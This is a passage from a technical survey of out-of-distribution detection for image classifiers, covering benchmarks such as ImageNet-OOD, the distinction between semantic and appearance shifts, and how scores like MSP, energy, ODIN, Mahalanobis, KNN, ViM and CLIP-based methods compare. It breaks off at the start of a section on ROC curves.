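In 2023, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes that otherwise resembles ImageNet-1K as closely as possible. They took the images from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that contains ImageNet-1K. Its creators gathered all the images by the same process, so the new classes should not bring in a different style. The class names come from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific.

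ImageNet-OOD excludes the thousand known classes and all categories above or below them in the WordNet tree, so that every new class is clearly absent from the label list. "Frozen dessert", for example, is excluded because it may include pictures of ice cream, which is a known class. Everything under "organism" is also excluded because the tree is inconsistent there: it does not connect "herbivore" with "cattle", although pictures of herbivores include cattle. After 637 of the remaining classes were selected by hand, another six hours were spent removing images that might have the wrong label. The final set has 31,807 images but no animals or plants, so it cannot be used to test how a detector handles an unlisted species.

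The next table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 ImageNet classifiers. The first two columns compare ordinary ImageNet photographs with images of new classes. These images come from OpenImage-O, which was collected outside ImageNet, in the first column and from ImageNet-OOD in the second. The last column replaces the ordinary ImageNet photographs with sketches of known classes. ASH-B removes many feature values before computing a score, and KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images.

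| Score | ImageNet vs OpenImage-O | ImageNet vs ImageNet-OOD | Known-class sketches vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

Four newer scores beat the MSP by 3 to 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, but their advantage almost disappeared on ImageNet-OOD, where the best of the study's nine scores was less than one point ahead. Differences in image source probably explain part of the advantage on OpenImage-O, although the two sets also contain different classes. Every AUROC in the last column is below 50%, so the detectors usually scored a photograph of a new class higher than a sketch of a known one, though the MSP made this mistake least often.

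To check whether sketches are easier to detect than new classes only because they are further from the training images, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky used a similar set, the renditions in ImageNet-R. They used a separate network, trained without labels on other photographs, to measure how far each image was from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-1K. They then divided both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups by distance. At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct all separated the renditions from the in-distribution images better than they separated the new classes. The result depends on that network's measure of similarity, but it suggests that distance alone does not explain the difference.

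A photograph of an ostrich shows the same effect. The classifier labelled it correctly with almost 100% confidence, and its MSP and three newer scores (energy, ViM and ReAct) were each higher than those of 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. When the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still gave the right label with 98% confidence, and the MSP was still higher than that of 95.3% of those images. The percentage fell to 83.7% for energy, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct.

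One test used five untrained networks with random weights. These networks had learned nothing about any class, so their scores should not separate familiar from unfamiliar images, and on ImageNet-OOD they did not. But under seven scores, blurred images consistently ranked as less familiar than ordinary photographs, and noisy images and renditions as more familiar. Some of the response to appearance must therefore come from the network's structure and the way the score works, not from training.

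Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2024 tests on a ResNet-50. The energy score's AUROC was 6.5 points higher than the MSP's on renditions and 3.4 points higher on corrupted photographs. On new ImageNet classes, it was equal to the MSP's or slightly lower. They also tested Outlier Exposure, a training method that teaches a classifier to spread its probabilities evenly on a collection of extra images. It had worked extremely well on small benchmarks, where the extra images resembled the OOD test images. On the large tests, neither of the two extra collections improved the average result for new classes or for changed appearance. An extra collection can cover only some of the ways images may differ from ImageNet.

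### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer detectors perform better on average, but new classes that resemble the known ones are still hard to detect. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) tested a method that uses the values in several layers of a classifier. For each layer, a small network called a sparse autoencoder describes these values with a limited number of active features. The score measures how closely the features match the average for the predicted class.

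On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the method had an average AUROC of 92.4% across eight sets of new classes, compared with 89.4% for the best of seven older methods. Its AUROC was 98.6% on MNIST's handwritten digits but 72.6% on SSB-Hard, whose new classes closely resemble ImageNet's. At the 95% threshold, the detector wrongly accepted 83.8% of the SSB-Hard images. On a ResNet-50, the older maximum logit method had a higher AUROC on SSB-Hard, at 72.5% compared with 64.3%. The study lists MNIST as a semantic shift, but handwritten digits also look nothing like ImageNet's photographs, so the method's high average does not measure the detection of new classes alone.

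The study also found that the most useful layer depends on the type of shift. Corrupted photographs stood out best in earlier layers and largely overlapped with ordinary ones in the last layer. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that held-out CIFAR-10 classes produced unusual activity only in later layers, whereas street-number images already did so in early layers. This makes sense if early layers respond to edges and textures and later layers respond to objects. However, in the 2026 study, the last layer was best for detecting both NINCO, a set of new classes, and ImageNet-R, which changes the style but keeps the classes, so a detector cannot simply use early layers for changes in appearance and late layers for changes in meaning.

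*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) separates semantic from non-semantic shift within ImageNet. For semantic shift, it treats 314 of the thousand classes as known and the other 686 as new, so the new classes keep ImageNet's usual appearance. For non-semantic shift, it uses changed images of the 314 known classes from four ImageNet variants, including sketches and renditions.

Recent studies disagree on whether a detector should reject changed images. *ClusterMine* (2025) calls for detectors that ignore changes in appearance. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), however, tested detectors that had been tuned on new classes, using changed images, and counted a higher detection rate as an improvement.

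A score that responds to both shifts also does not indicate which one occurred. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* proves a general version of this limit. Suppose a fox photograph and a dog sketch both score 0.6. Replacing fox photographs with dog sketches that have the same score changes the images but not the distribution of scores. Whenever different images share a score, there are at least two different OOD distributions whose scores follow exactly the ID distribution, and no threshold can separate them. The proof shows that such distributions exist, but not that foxes and sketches are an example.

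The paper's experiments suggest that the problem is common in practice. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the OOD images included mirrored and partly blacked-out photographs, photographs with small changes computed to mislead the classifier, butterflies and handwritten digits. The MSP separated them from ID images with an average AUROC of 82.6%, but a second network given only the MSP identified the type of OOD image correctly just 37.6% of the time. With all the older scores together, it reached 70.8%, almost as high as the 71.3% for the paper's own method, DISC, which compares an image with reconstructions made at different noise levels. On ImageNet, the older scores together reached only 33.7%, compared with 62.0% for DISC. However, the second network needs labelled examples of each type of shift, and DISC takes much more computation than a single score.

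### Classifiers trained on one kind of image

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain many kinds of scenes and objects, but a medical classifier may be trained only on microscope images of tissue. In *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), Yang, Kar and colleagues argue that such a classifier loses the information needed to recognise other kinds of images. Detecting that an image shows tissue doesn't help a network distinguish types of colon tissue, because all of its training images show tissue.

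The formal argument divides an image $x$ into class features $x_y$, which help predict the label, and domain features $x_d$, which identify the kind of image and are independent of the class features. Mutual information $I(a;b)$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero if they are independent. The theory assumes that training chooses the network's internal representation $z$ to minimise

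$$\mathcal{L} = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y)$$

The first term penalizes all information that $z$ keeps about the image, and the second rewards information about the label $y$. Keeping domain features increases the penalty without adding information about the label, so the best representation that still predicts the label has $I(x_d; z) = 0$.

Real training does not minimise this expression exactly, and the researchers accept that some domain information may remain. They tested the idea on 11 datasets, including satellite images, playing cards, plant diseases, food and two kinds of tissue. For each dataset, they trained classifiers on two thirds of the classes and held out the rest as new classes from the same domain. OOD images from other domains came from eight datasets, including handwritten digits, textures, natural photographs and chest X-rays. The table gives the average FPR95 (lower is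 better) for ten of the 11 datasets. Unless stated otherwise, the features come from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the dataset.

| Detector | New classes, same domain | Images from other domains |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.8% | 38.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, DINOv2 features without fine-tuning | 79.7% | 0.9% |
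| Domain filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% |

DINOv2 is a general image model pretrained on a wide variety of images. Its features were almost always enough to detect a foreign domain but were poor for detecting new classes within the training domain. The domain filter in the last row first rejects images that are too far from the training images in DINOv2's features, using a threshold that accepts 99% of the training images. It then uses the fine-tuned classifier's features to assess the rest. This removed most of the mistakes on other domains and had little effect on the detection of new classes.

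The results support a weaker claim than complete collapse. The Mahalanobis method used the fine-tuned network and still rejected most foreign images, so the network must have kept some domain information. Yang, Kar and colleagues also acknowledge that poor detection does not prove the information has disappeared, because a score may make poor use of it. The filter had trouble with the eleventh dataset, pictures of rocks. Outliers such as a marble countertop pushed the threshold so far out that the filter and nearest neighbours together accepted 52.5% of foreign images. Lowering the share of accepted training images from 99% to 98% reduced this to 27.9%.

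### Where the distinction depends on the labels

Whether an unlisted breed of dog is a new class depends on how fine the labels are. For a classifier that names breeds, a photograph of that breed is a semantic shift because no label fits. For a classifier with one label, "dog", for all breeds, the same photograph shows a known class in an unusual form. In Wang and colleagues' terms, ear shape and coat length are semantic attributes for the first classifier and covariate attributes for the second.

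The label list does not always show which distinctions a network has learned. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give the example of a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles, for which they call a cat a "semantically-grounded covariate shift". To keep such cases out of ImageNet-OOD, they looked for the broadest WordNet categories that would still separate the known classes, and chose new classes outside those categories. This removes many ambiguous cases but makes the test less useful for tasks where fine differences matter, such as telling a poisonous mushroom from an edible one.

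New classes also differ from known ones to varying degrees. One of Wang and colleagues' 2024 tests used 200 bird species, divided into known and unknown, with the unknown species sorted by how many visual attributes they shared with the known ones. The MSP of a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 88.1% for the easier unknown species, which shared fewer attributes, and 79.4% for the harder ones. If the classifier only had to recognise birds, all 200 species would belong to a known class.

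The word "domain" raises the same difficulty. Yang, Kar and colleagues note that domains form a hierarchy, from cats to mammals to animals. A dataset of cats has a single domain if the domain is "cats", and so does a dataset of mammals if the domain is "mammals". The wider the domain, the fewer features all its images share.

Backgrounds cause a different problem because they can vary with the class. In principle, a background is a covariate attribute, since a gull in a forest is still a gull. But if nearly all the gulls in the training data appear over water, the network may rely on the water to predict the label. A forest background then removes evidence the classifier has learned to use. A new class can also come with a new background. A detector that flags photographs of camels may be responding to the desert, in which case it would miss a camel in a field.

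Wang and colleagues tested background changes with Waterbirds, a dataset of photographs of known bird species pasted onto new backgrounds. The MSP had AUROCs of 81.7% and 75.3% on the dataset's two parts, only 4 to 6 points below its results for new species. It therefore responded to a new background almost as strongly as to a new species. Some of this response may come from the pasting itself, which can leave unnatural edges or lighting.

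### Near-OOD and far-OOD

Researchers often divide OOD test sets into near-OOD sets, which closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD sets, which hardly resemble it. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues relate this division to the two axes: near-OOD images differ from the training data only in class, while far-OOD images also differ considerably in appearance. By this rule, DomainNet's photographs of new classes are near-OOD, and its sketches of new classes are far-OOD.

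Other researchers measure nearness by meaning. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) attributes the difficulty of near-OOD detection to strong semantic overlap with the training classes. Under both approaches a fox is near-OOD, because it resembles a dog in meaning and appearance. They disagree about a photograph of a truck taken with the same camera as the animal pictures. The truck is near-OOD if only a change in appearance makes an image far-OOD, but it is far-OOD when judged by meaning, because a truck has little in common with any animal.

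The same paper also applies "near" and "far" to changes in appearance. Light fog, for example, would be a near shift, and a sketch would be a far one. The paper says the terms mainly describe how difficult a shift is, not a measured distance. If researchers call a dataset "near" because detectors struggle with it, the finding that near-OOD data are harder is true by definition.

When "near" and "far" refer to visual resemblance, far-OOD images are often easier to detect, as the 2026 results on MNIST and SSB-Hard show, but there are clear exceptions. In the same study, the energy score on the vision transformer had an AUROC of 58.8% on SSB-Hard and only 52.7% on MNIST, although the digits look far less like ImageNet. The reversal can be larger for classifiers trained on a single domain. For the colon-tissue classifier, an MSP detector at the 95% threshold wrongly accepted 3.3% of chest X-rays,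 which are also medical images, but 38.2% of handwritten digits and 96.1% of photographs of textures.

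## How scoring functions rate an image

One network can supply many scores for the same image, because a single number cannot hold all the information in its features and logits. Scores based on softmax depend only on the differences between the logits. Other scores use the size of the logits, or the position of the image's features among those of the training images. The choice of score determines which unfamiliar images a detector can reject.

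### Probabilities and logits

The maximum softmax probability (MSP), the maximum logit and the energy score use only the logits:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} \qquad S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_k z_k \qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Three invented images show how these scores differ for a classifier with three classes:

| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
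|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1 | 0.9995 | 10 | 10.0005 |
| 4, −4, −5 | 0.9995 | 4 | 4.0005 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 0.3333 | 4 | 5.0986 |

In the first two rows, the top logit exceeds the others by 8 and 9, so the MSP is the same. If familiar images usually produce a top logit near 10, the second image is suspicious. No threshold on the MSP can separate it from the first, but a threshold on the maximum logit or the energy can.

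The third image fits all three classes equally well. Its MSP is the lowest possible, its maximum logit equals that of the second image, and its energy is higher than the second image's. The scores are linked by a simple identity:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

The subtraction removes the overall level of the logits and leaves only the lead of the top one.

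The energy score, which reflects the overall level of the logits, works better on some networks than on others. In 2026, Karmacharya and colleagues tested it on two ImageNet classifiers, using the same eight sets of new classes for both. Its average AUROC was 87.1% on a ResNet-50 but 70.8% on a vision transformer.

### Confidence that assumes a known class

Hsu and colleagues explain overconfidence with the rule for conditional probability. Softmax gives the probability of a label on the assumption that the image is in-distribution. If $d_{\text{in}}$ stands for that assumption, then

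$$p(y \mid d_{\text{in}}, x) = \frac{p(y, d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}{p(d_{\text{in}} \mid x)}$$

Suppose an image has a 0.1 probability of being in-distribution and a 0.09 probability of being both in-distribution and a cat. If the image is in-distribution, the probability that it is a cat is 0.09 divided by 0.1, or 0.9. Cat is therefore the known class that fits best. But a detector needs the probability that the image is in-distribution, 0.1, which an ordinary classifier does not compute.

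Their method, DeConf, builds this division into the network. Each logit becomes a ratio, $z_k = h_k(x)/g(x)$. In DeConf-C, one version of the method, $h_k$ is the cosine similarity between the image's features and a learned vector for class $k$. The network also computes the divisor $g$, a number between 0 and 1, from the features. After training, the score is the largest $h_k$.

Ideally, $h_k$ behaves like the numerator of the formula and $g$ like the denominator, but the training doesn't guarantee this. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to learn the two quantities without OOD examples. In a 2020 test, the change also lowered a CIFAR-100 classifier's accuracy from 77.0% to 75.9%.

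### ODIN

ODIN, the detector that Liang and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps the softmax but changes its input in two ways. It first divides every logit by a temperature $T$:

$$S_k(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and it can also change which of two images scores higher. For example, one image might have logits of 6, 3 and 3, and another 6, 4 and −6. At $T=1$, the top probability is 0.909 for the first image and 0.881 for the second. At $T=1000$, the order reverses, with 0.3340 for the first and 0.3349 for the second. The ordinary softmax score depends mostly on the gap between the two highest logits, which is 3 for the first image and 2 for the second. At a high temperature, the gaps between the top logit and each of the others count about equally, and the average gap is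 3 for the first image and 7 for the second.

Temperature alone cannot separate logits of (10, 2, 1) from (4, −4, −5), because their differences remain equal at every temperature.

ODIN's other step changes the image itself. Let $\hat{y}$ be the predicted label. The detector computes a new image

$$\tilde{x} = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(-\nabla_x \log S_{\hat{y}}(x;T)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x$ shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the score. ODIN moves every pixel by the same small amount, $\varepsilon$, in the direction that raises the score. Attackers use the same technique in reverse to push a classifier towards a wrong label. Liang and colleagues found that the change tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images, which widens the gap between them. The detector compares the altered image's score with the threshold, but an accepted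 image keeps the label the classifier gave to the original.

ODIN's best-known result, from 2017, used a DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and cropped Tiny ImageNet images as OOD data, ODIN had an FPR95 of 4.3%, compared with 34.7% for the MSP. The improvement was smaller on a Wide ResNet, where the FPR95 fell from 38.9% to 23.4% with the same datasets.

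These results depended on tuning with OOD data. For each OOD test set, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images and tried ten temperatures and 21 values of $\varepsilon$. They kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 on those images, then tested ODIN on the rest of the set. A developer who does not know what unfamiliar images will arrive cannot tune ODIN this way. However, they reported that the choice of OOD images for tuning seemed to matter little.

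In 2020, Hsu and colleagues tested a version of ODIN without OOD tuning. They fixed the temperature at 1,000 and chose the size of the image change, $\varepsilon$, that gave ID validation images the highest total score. With a CIFAR-10 DenseNet and resized Tiny ImageNet pictures, this version rejected 51.9% of the OOD images at the 95% threshold, and the MSP rejected 47.4%. An earlier paper had reported 92.4% for ODIN with OOD tuning. DeConf-C, combined with the same kind of image change, rejected 95.8% without OOD data.

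Tuning on OOD images improved results in four of the six comparisons. But for a CIFAR-100 classifier and the same OOD images, the untuned version rejected 59.4% and the tuned version rejected 42.6%.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested ODIN on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using street numbers, 50 classes from CIFAR-100 and random noise as OOD data. ODIN's average AUROC was 88.7%, close to that of a nearest-neighbour score (89.7%) and an ensemble of five networks (88.3%).

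### Distances between features

A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 computes 512 features but only ten logits, so very different features can produce the same logits. Distance scores avoid this loss of information by comparing an image's features directly with those of the training images.

The Mahalanobis score first averages the features $f(x)$ of the training images in each class $c$, which gives a class mean $\mu_c$. It also computes a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features vary around these means. The score is the negative distance to the closest mean:

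$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix makes the distance depend on how much the training images vary in each direction. Suppose a network has two independent features, with standard deviations of 3 and 1, and a class mean at zero. An image at (3, 0) has a distance of 1, because a deviation of 3 is ordinary for the first feature. An image at (0, 3) has a distance of 9, although its Euclidean distance from the mean is the same.

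The original method took a weighted sum of the scores from several layers. Like ODIN, it used OOD data for tuning, choosing the weights on a small set of ID and OOD images. Hsu and colleagues weighted every layer equally instead.

Nearest-neighbour scores make no assumption about the shape of a class. They store the features of the training images and find the $k$-th closest to the new image. In the usual form, the system first scales each feature vector to length one, written $\hat{f}$:

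$$S_{\text{KNN}}(x) = -\big\lVert \hat{f}(x) - \hat{f}(x_{(k)}) \big\rVert$$

Here $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest training image. An image far from every class mean can still score high if a few unusual training images are close to it.

Which distance works better depends on the network. In the 2026 tests by Karmacharya and colleagues, the Mahalanobis score had an average AUROC of 89.4% on the vision transformer and 74.0% on the ResNet-50. The nearest-neighbour score varied less, averaging 87.4% and 87.2% respectively.

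ViM combines both kinds of information. It takes the energy score and subtracts a penalty for features that point in unusual directions:

$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x) = \log\sum_k e^{z_k} - \alpha\,\big\lVert f^{\perp}(x) \big\rVert$$

The vector $f^{\perp}$ is the part of the features that lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. In the same tests, ViM averaged an AUROC of 89.3% on both networks.

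### Scores from image-text models

CLIP can classify images without training on the user's own dataset. As Humblot-Renaux and colleagues describe, the user turns each class name into a short text $p_k$, such as "a photo of a cat". One network, $E_T$, converts the text into a vector, and another, $E_I$, does the same for the image. The cosine similarity $s_k$ measures how well the two vectors match. Maximum concept matching (MCM) then applies a softmax to the similarities and takes the highest value:

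$$s_k = \cos\big(E_I(x), E_T(p_k)\big) \qquad\qquad S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

The MCM score is the MSP computed from similarities instead of logits, and the temperature has a large effect on it. CLIP's usual classifier multiplies the similarities by 100, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.01. If an image has similarities of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 to three class names, its MCM score is 0.997 at this temperature and 0.349 at a temperature of 1.

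Image-text models also allow a comparison that an ordinary classifier cannot make. The user can add names outside the label list and measure how much of the probability stays on the known classes:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{known}} e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{known}} e^{s_k/T} + \sum_{m\,\in\,\text{added}} e^{s_m/T}}$$

Suppose a photograph of a fox has similarities of 0.24 to "dog", 0.22 to "cat" and 0.29 to "fox". With only "dog" and "cat" on the list and a temperature of 0.01, the MCM score is 0.88. When the user adds "fox", the combined softmax probability of the known classes, "dog" and "cat", drops to 0.008.

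Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that knowing the names of all the OOD classes in advance can be an unfair advantage. The NegLabel method therefore picks the words in the WordNet database that differ most from the known class names. This should work better for OOD classes that are very different from the known classes than for similar ones, since a search for words unlike "dog" is unlikely to produce "fox".

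CLIP's scores also depend on how well CLIP recognizes the images and the class names. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report that it classifies ImageNet-like photographs well but does much worse on textures and satellite images. For new texture classes, a ResNet-18 trained on textures clearly outperformed CLIP. In general, they found that CLIP was stronger on far-OOD images and that an ordinary classifier could do well on near-OOD ones, so they combine the two types of model.

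### New scores from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods adjust the logits or features to correct weaknesses of the older scores. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose LogitGap. It sorts the logits from largest to smallest, $z'_1, \dots, z'_K$, and averages the lead of the first over the others:

$$S_{\text{LogitGap}}(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=2}^{K}\big(z'_1 - z'_j\big)$$

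In tests with CLIP, ID images tended to have a higher top logit than OOD images and lower logits for the remaining classes. LogitGap uses both differences by subtracting the average of the remaining logits from the top logit. The MSP hardly changes once one class is far ahead, but LogitGap keeps growing as the lead widens. When the logits change from (10, 2, 1) to (20, 2, 1), LogitGap rises from 8.5 to 18.5, while the MSP rises only from 0.9995 to almost exactly 1.

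The score still omits some of the information that softmax discards. It also gives 8.5 to (4, −4, −5), so it cannot separate the first two images in the earlier table. It is close to ODIN's temperature step, because a softmax at a very high temperature ranks images almost exactly by this average gap.

The paper proves that LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than MCM's if MCM's temperature exceeds $2(K-1)$, where $K$ is the number of classes. For a thousand classes, that is 1,998. The two scores rank images almost identically at such temperatures, so the theorem is little help in comparing them at the much lower temperatures common with CLIP.

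LogitGap also averages over only the top $N$ logits, because the smallest ones belong to classes unrelated to the image and mostly add noise. It chooses $N$ using at most 100 ID images and imitation OOD data, which it creates by blending the features of those images and adding random noise. The method therefore needs no real OOD images, but the choice of $N$ depends on how well the imitations resemble them.

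Other methods change the features before the last layer turns them into logits. ReAct replaces every feature value above a limit $b$ with $b$. SCALE multiplies all the values by $e^r$, where $r$ is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of the largest ones. If no feature is negative, $r$ is at least 1. Many newer networks produce negative features, which can make $r$ fall below 1 or even become negative, so the multiplication no longer has its intended effect.

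*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) identifies this problem and proposes a method, RAS, that avoids it. RAS sorts the features of each ID image by size and averages the sorted lists into a standard profile. For a new image, it replaces the largest feature value with the largest value in the profile, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. With a profile of 6, 3 and 1, features of (2, 9, 0.5) become (3, 6, 1). After this step, images differ only in the order of their feature values. The last layer then computes the logits, and the energy score is calculated from them.

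The table shows average results on ImageNet, with AUROC first and FPR95 second. ASH-S is related to SCALE but also sets the smaller features to zero.

| Change before the energy score | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0% / 50.5% | 72.4% / 88.5% |
| ReAct | 87.2% / 42.5% | 79.1% / 66.2% |
| SCALE | 90.4% / 34.0% | 68.6% / 89.5% |
| ASH-S | 89.7% / 35.1% | 22.7% / 98.7% |
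| RAS | 86.6% / 40.9% | 81.5% / 55.2% |

SCALE was best on the ResNet-50 but worse than the unmodified energy score on the transformer. ASH-S did so badly on the transformer that it usually scored OOD images higher than ID images. RAS had the lowest FPR95 in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and network, and the highest AUROC in five. It needed no tuning, whereas the competing methods used settings tuned on OOD images.

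RAS mostly works by making the scores less spread out. On the ResNet-50, the standard deviation of the energy score fell from 4.38 to 3.12 for ImageNet images and from 2.48 to 1.87 on average for OOD images. The mean scores of the two groups moved slightly closer together, but their scores overlapped less. The AUROC rose by 4.8 points on iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs, but fell by 0.8 points on the near-OOD set SSB-Hard.

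### Unusual features and uncertain labels

Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that better formulas cannot solve the underlying problem, which is that the scores do not measure what a detector should establish, namely whether an image comes from outside the in-distribution data. Distance scores measure whether the image's features are unusual for this network, and softmax and logit scores measure how strongly the network favours one known label.

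The training objective rewards only features that separate the known classes, and one result is the overlap between dogs and cats in the three-class network. To check whether larger networks have the same problem, the researchers took two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet. For each, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ID images from those of a particular OOD set. A real detector would not have these labelled OOD examples, so they treated the classifier's performance as the best that any feature-based score could achieve. Even this classifier could not clearly separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD.

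Ordinary distance scores did even worse, because they also include features that don't help distinguish OOD images from in-distribution ones. The researchers used the OOD images to find a small number of useful feature directions and computed the Mahalanobis distance using only those. This raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect textures and the photographs in iNaturalist, so a developer would have to know which OOD images to expect before choosing the directions.

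A classifier's uncertainty is an imperfect sign that an image is OOD. Some ID images are ambiguous, such as ImageNet photographs with several objects that each have a label. These images scored so low that the AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. Classifiers can also label new images confidently. On pictures of striped textures, every score based on logits performed about as well as chance. In a smaller test, a network trained only on automobiles and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it did real trucks. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, the MSP's average FPR95 was 66.5%.

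One common remedy is to measure how much several plausible versions of a network disagree, for example with an ensemble. The versions disagree because there is too little training data to choose between them. More ID data makes them agree, even though a fox still belongs to none of the known classes. In an experiment with three known classes, this kind of detector became worse as the training set grew, and its performance approached that of a single network.

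Outlier Exposure improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the extra photographs used in training. It also lowered the network's accuracy on changed images of known classes, such as a dog in fog, by more than ten percentage points.

Li and colleagues also considered models that estimate how probable an image is under the training distribution. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image is OOD depend on a ratio:

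$$\frac{p(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{p(\text{ID}\mid x)} \propto \frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{ID})}$$

A model of the ID data gives only the denominator of the ratio of OOD to ID density. Suppose ID values follow a bell curve around 0 and OOD values one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID data gives −2 a lower score than 1, although −2 is much more likely than 1 to be ID. The best rule is to reject large values, but the ID data don't show which side the OOD values lie on.

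### What broader training changes

The experiments show that no score is reliable for every kind of OOD image. A score can still be useful without measuring novelty itself, as long as it ranks most ID images above most OOD images. How often it does so depends on what the network has learned. A network with three classes can tell them apart using very few features, so the confusion of dogs with cats is an extreme case.

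Li and colleagues' results support this reply. Across 54 networks, the MSP generally separated ImageNet from OOD images better when the network was more accurate. Above about 75% accuracy, the results on ImageNet-OOD varied more, and the pretraining data had a larger influence. On ImageNet-OOD, the MSP's FPR95 was 77.4% for a standard ResNet-50 but 56.2% for the largest of the broadly pretrained DINOv2 models. On textures, the figures were 66.2% and 48.0%. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining is useful but do not regard it as a solution.

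Broad pretraining partly addresses the claim that the features lack the necessary information. Under the label-set definition, a fox is OOD if the label set has no fox class, even if the network saw thousands of foxes in pretraining. Such a network may well have features that separate foxes from dogs. Some networks in the comparison had been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD. Their AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply, while their accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. This is an advantage if the unlisted classes that the classifier encounters in use are common objects. It is weaker evidence about objects that were also missing from the pretraining data.

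The remaining errors suggest that having the information is not enough. For the largest DINOv2 model, even the linear classifier trained with OOD examples was more than five points below a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six ordinary scores was further behind, and choosing the right features for the Mahalanobis distance closed much of that gap. Yang, Kar and colleagues reported that DINOv2's features did poorly on new classes within a narrow domain, which fits this explanation.

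Li and colleagues call the error of their linear classifier irreducible, but it applies only to that kind of classifier and to the features in the second-to-last layer. Earlier layers may hold information that the network later discards. The 2026 sparse-autoencoder method of Karmacharya and colleagues uses several layers. Let $v_l$ be the image's sparse features in layer $l$ and $m_{\hat{y},l}$ their average for the predicted class. Over a chosen set of layers $L$, the score is

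$$S(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\cos\big(v_l(x),\, m_{\hat{y},l}\big)$$

On the vision transformer, using several layers gave a higher AUROC than using the last layer alone on every test set. But the last layer was the best single layer for the new classes in NINCO, so using earlier layers does not remove the difficulty with similar classes.

Ray's 2026 experiments on CIFAR-10 give some support to the view that training for classification can worsen detection. Adding a training term that pulls the features of each class closer together improved the classifier's accuracy but lowered the average AUROC from 94.8% to 93.7%. The difference is small, and the detector's final stage was trained on street-number images from the dataset that also supplied one of the three OOD test sets. The result does not contradict the broader trend among the 54 networks, where accuracy and detection mostly improved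 together.

The objection to using uncertainty as a score also depends on what the detector is for. If it is meant to catch the classifier's errors, a low score for an ambiguous photograph is a useful warning when the label is wrong. A confident label on a striped texture is a failure whether the detector is meant to catch errors or images whose class is outside the label set.

Li and colleagues recommend methods that estimate the probability that an image comes from a different distribution. This requires an assumption about the alternatives, and the most direct way to supply one is to add a class for "anything else". They tested this with a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, since they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer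 to porcupines. Image-text models make it easier to include many alternatives, because each requires only a word instead of a set of training images.

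## How scoring functions are compared

Researchers compare scoring functions by running them on the same ID and OOD test images and measuring how well each one separates the two groups. Most papers report the AUROC, which summarizes performance across all thresholds, and the FPR95, which measures performance at only one. The two measures can rank the same detectors differently, because a few badly scored ID images can double the FPR95 while hardly changing the AUROC. Researchers also use "FPR95" and "detection error" for more than one quantity, so figures with the same name are not always comparable.

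### An ROC curve from thirty scores

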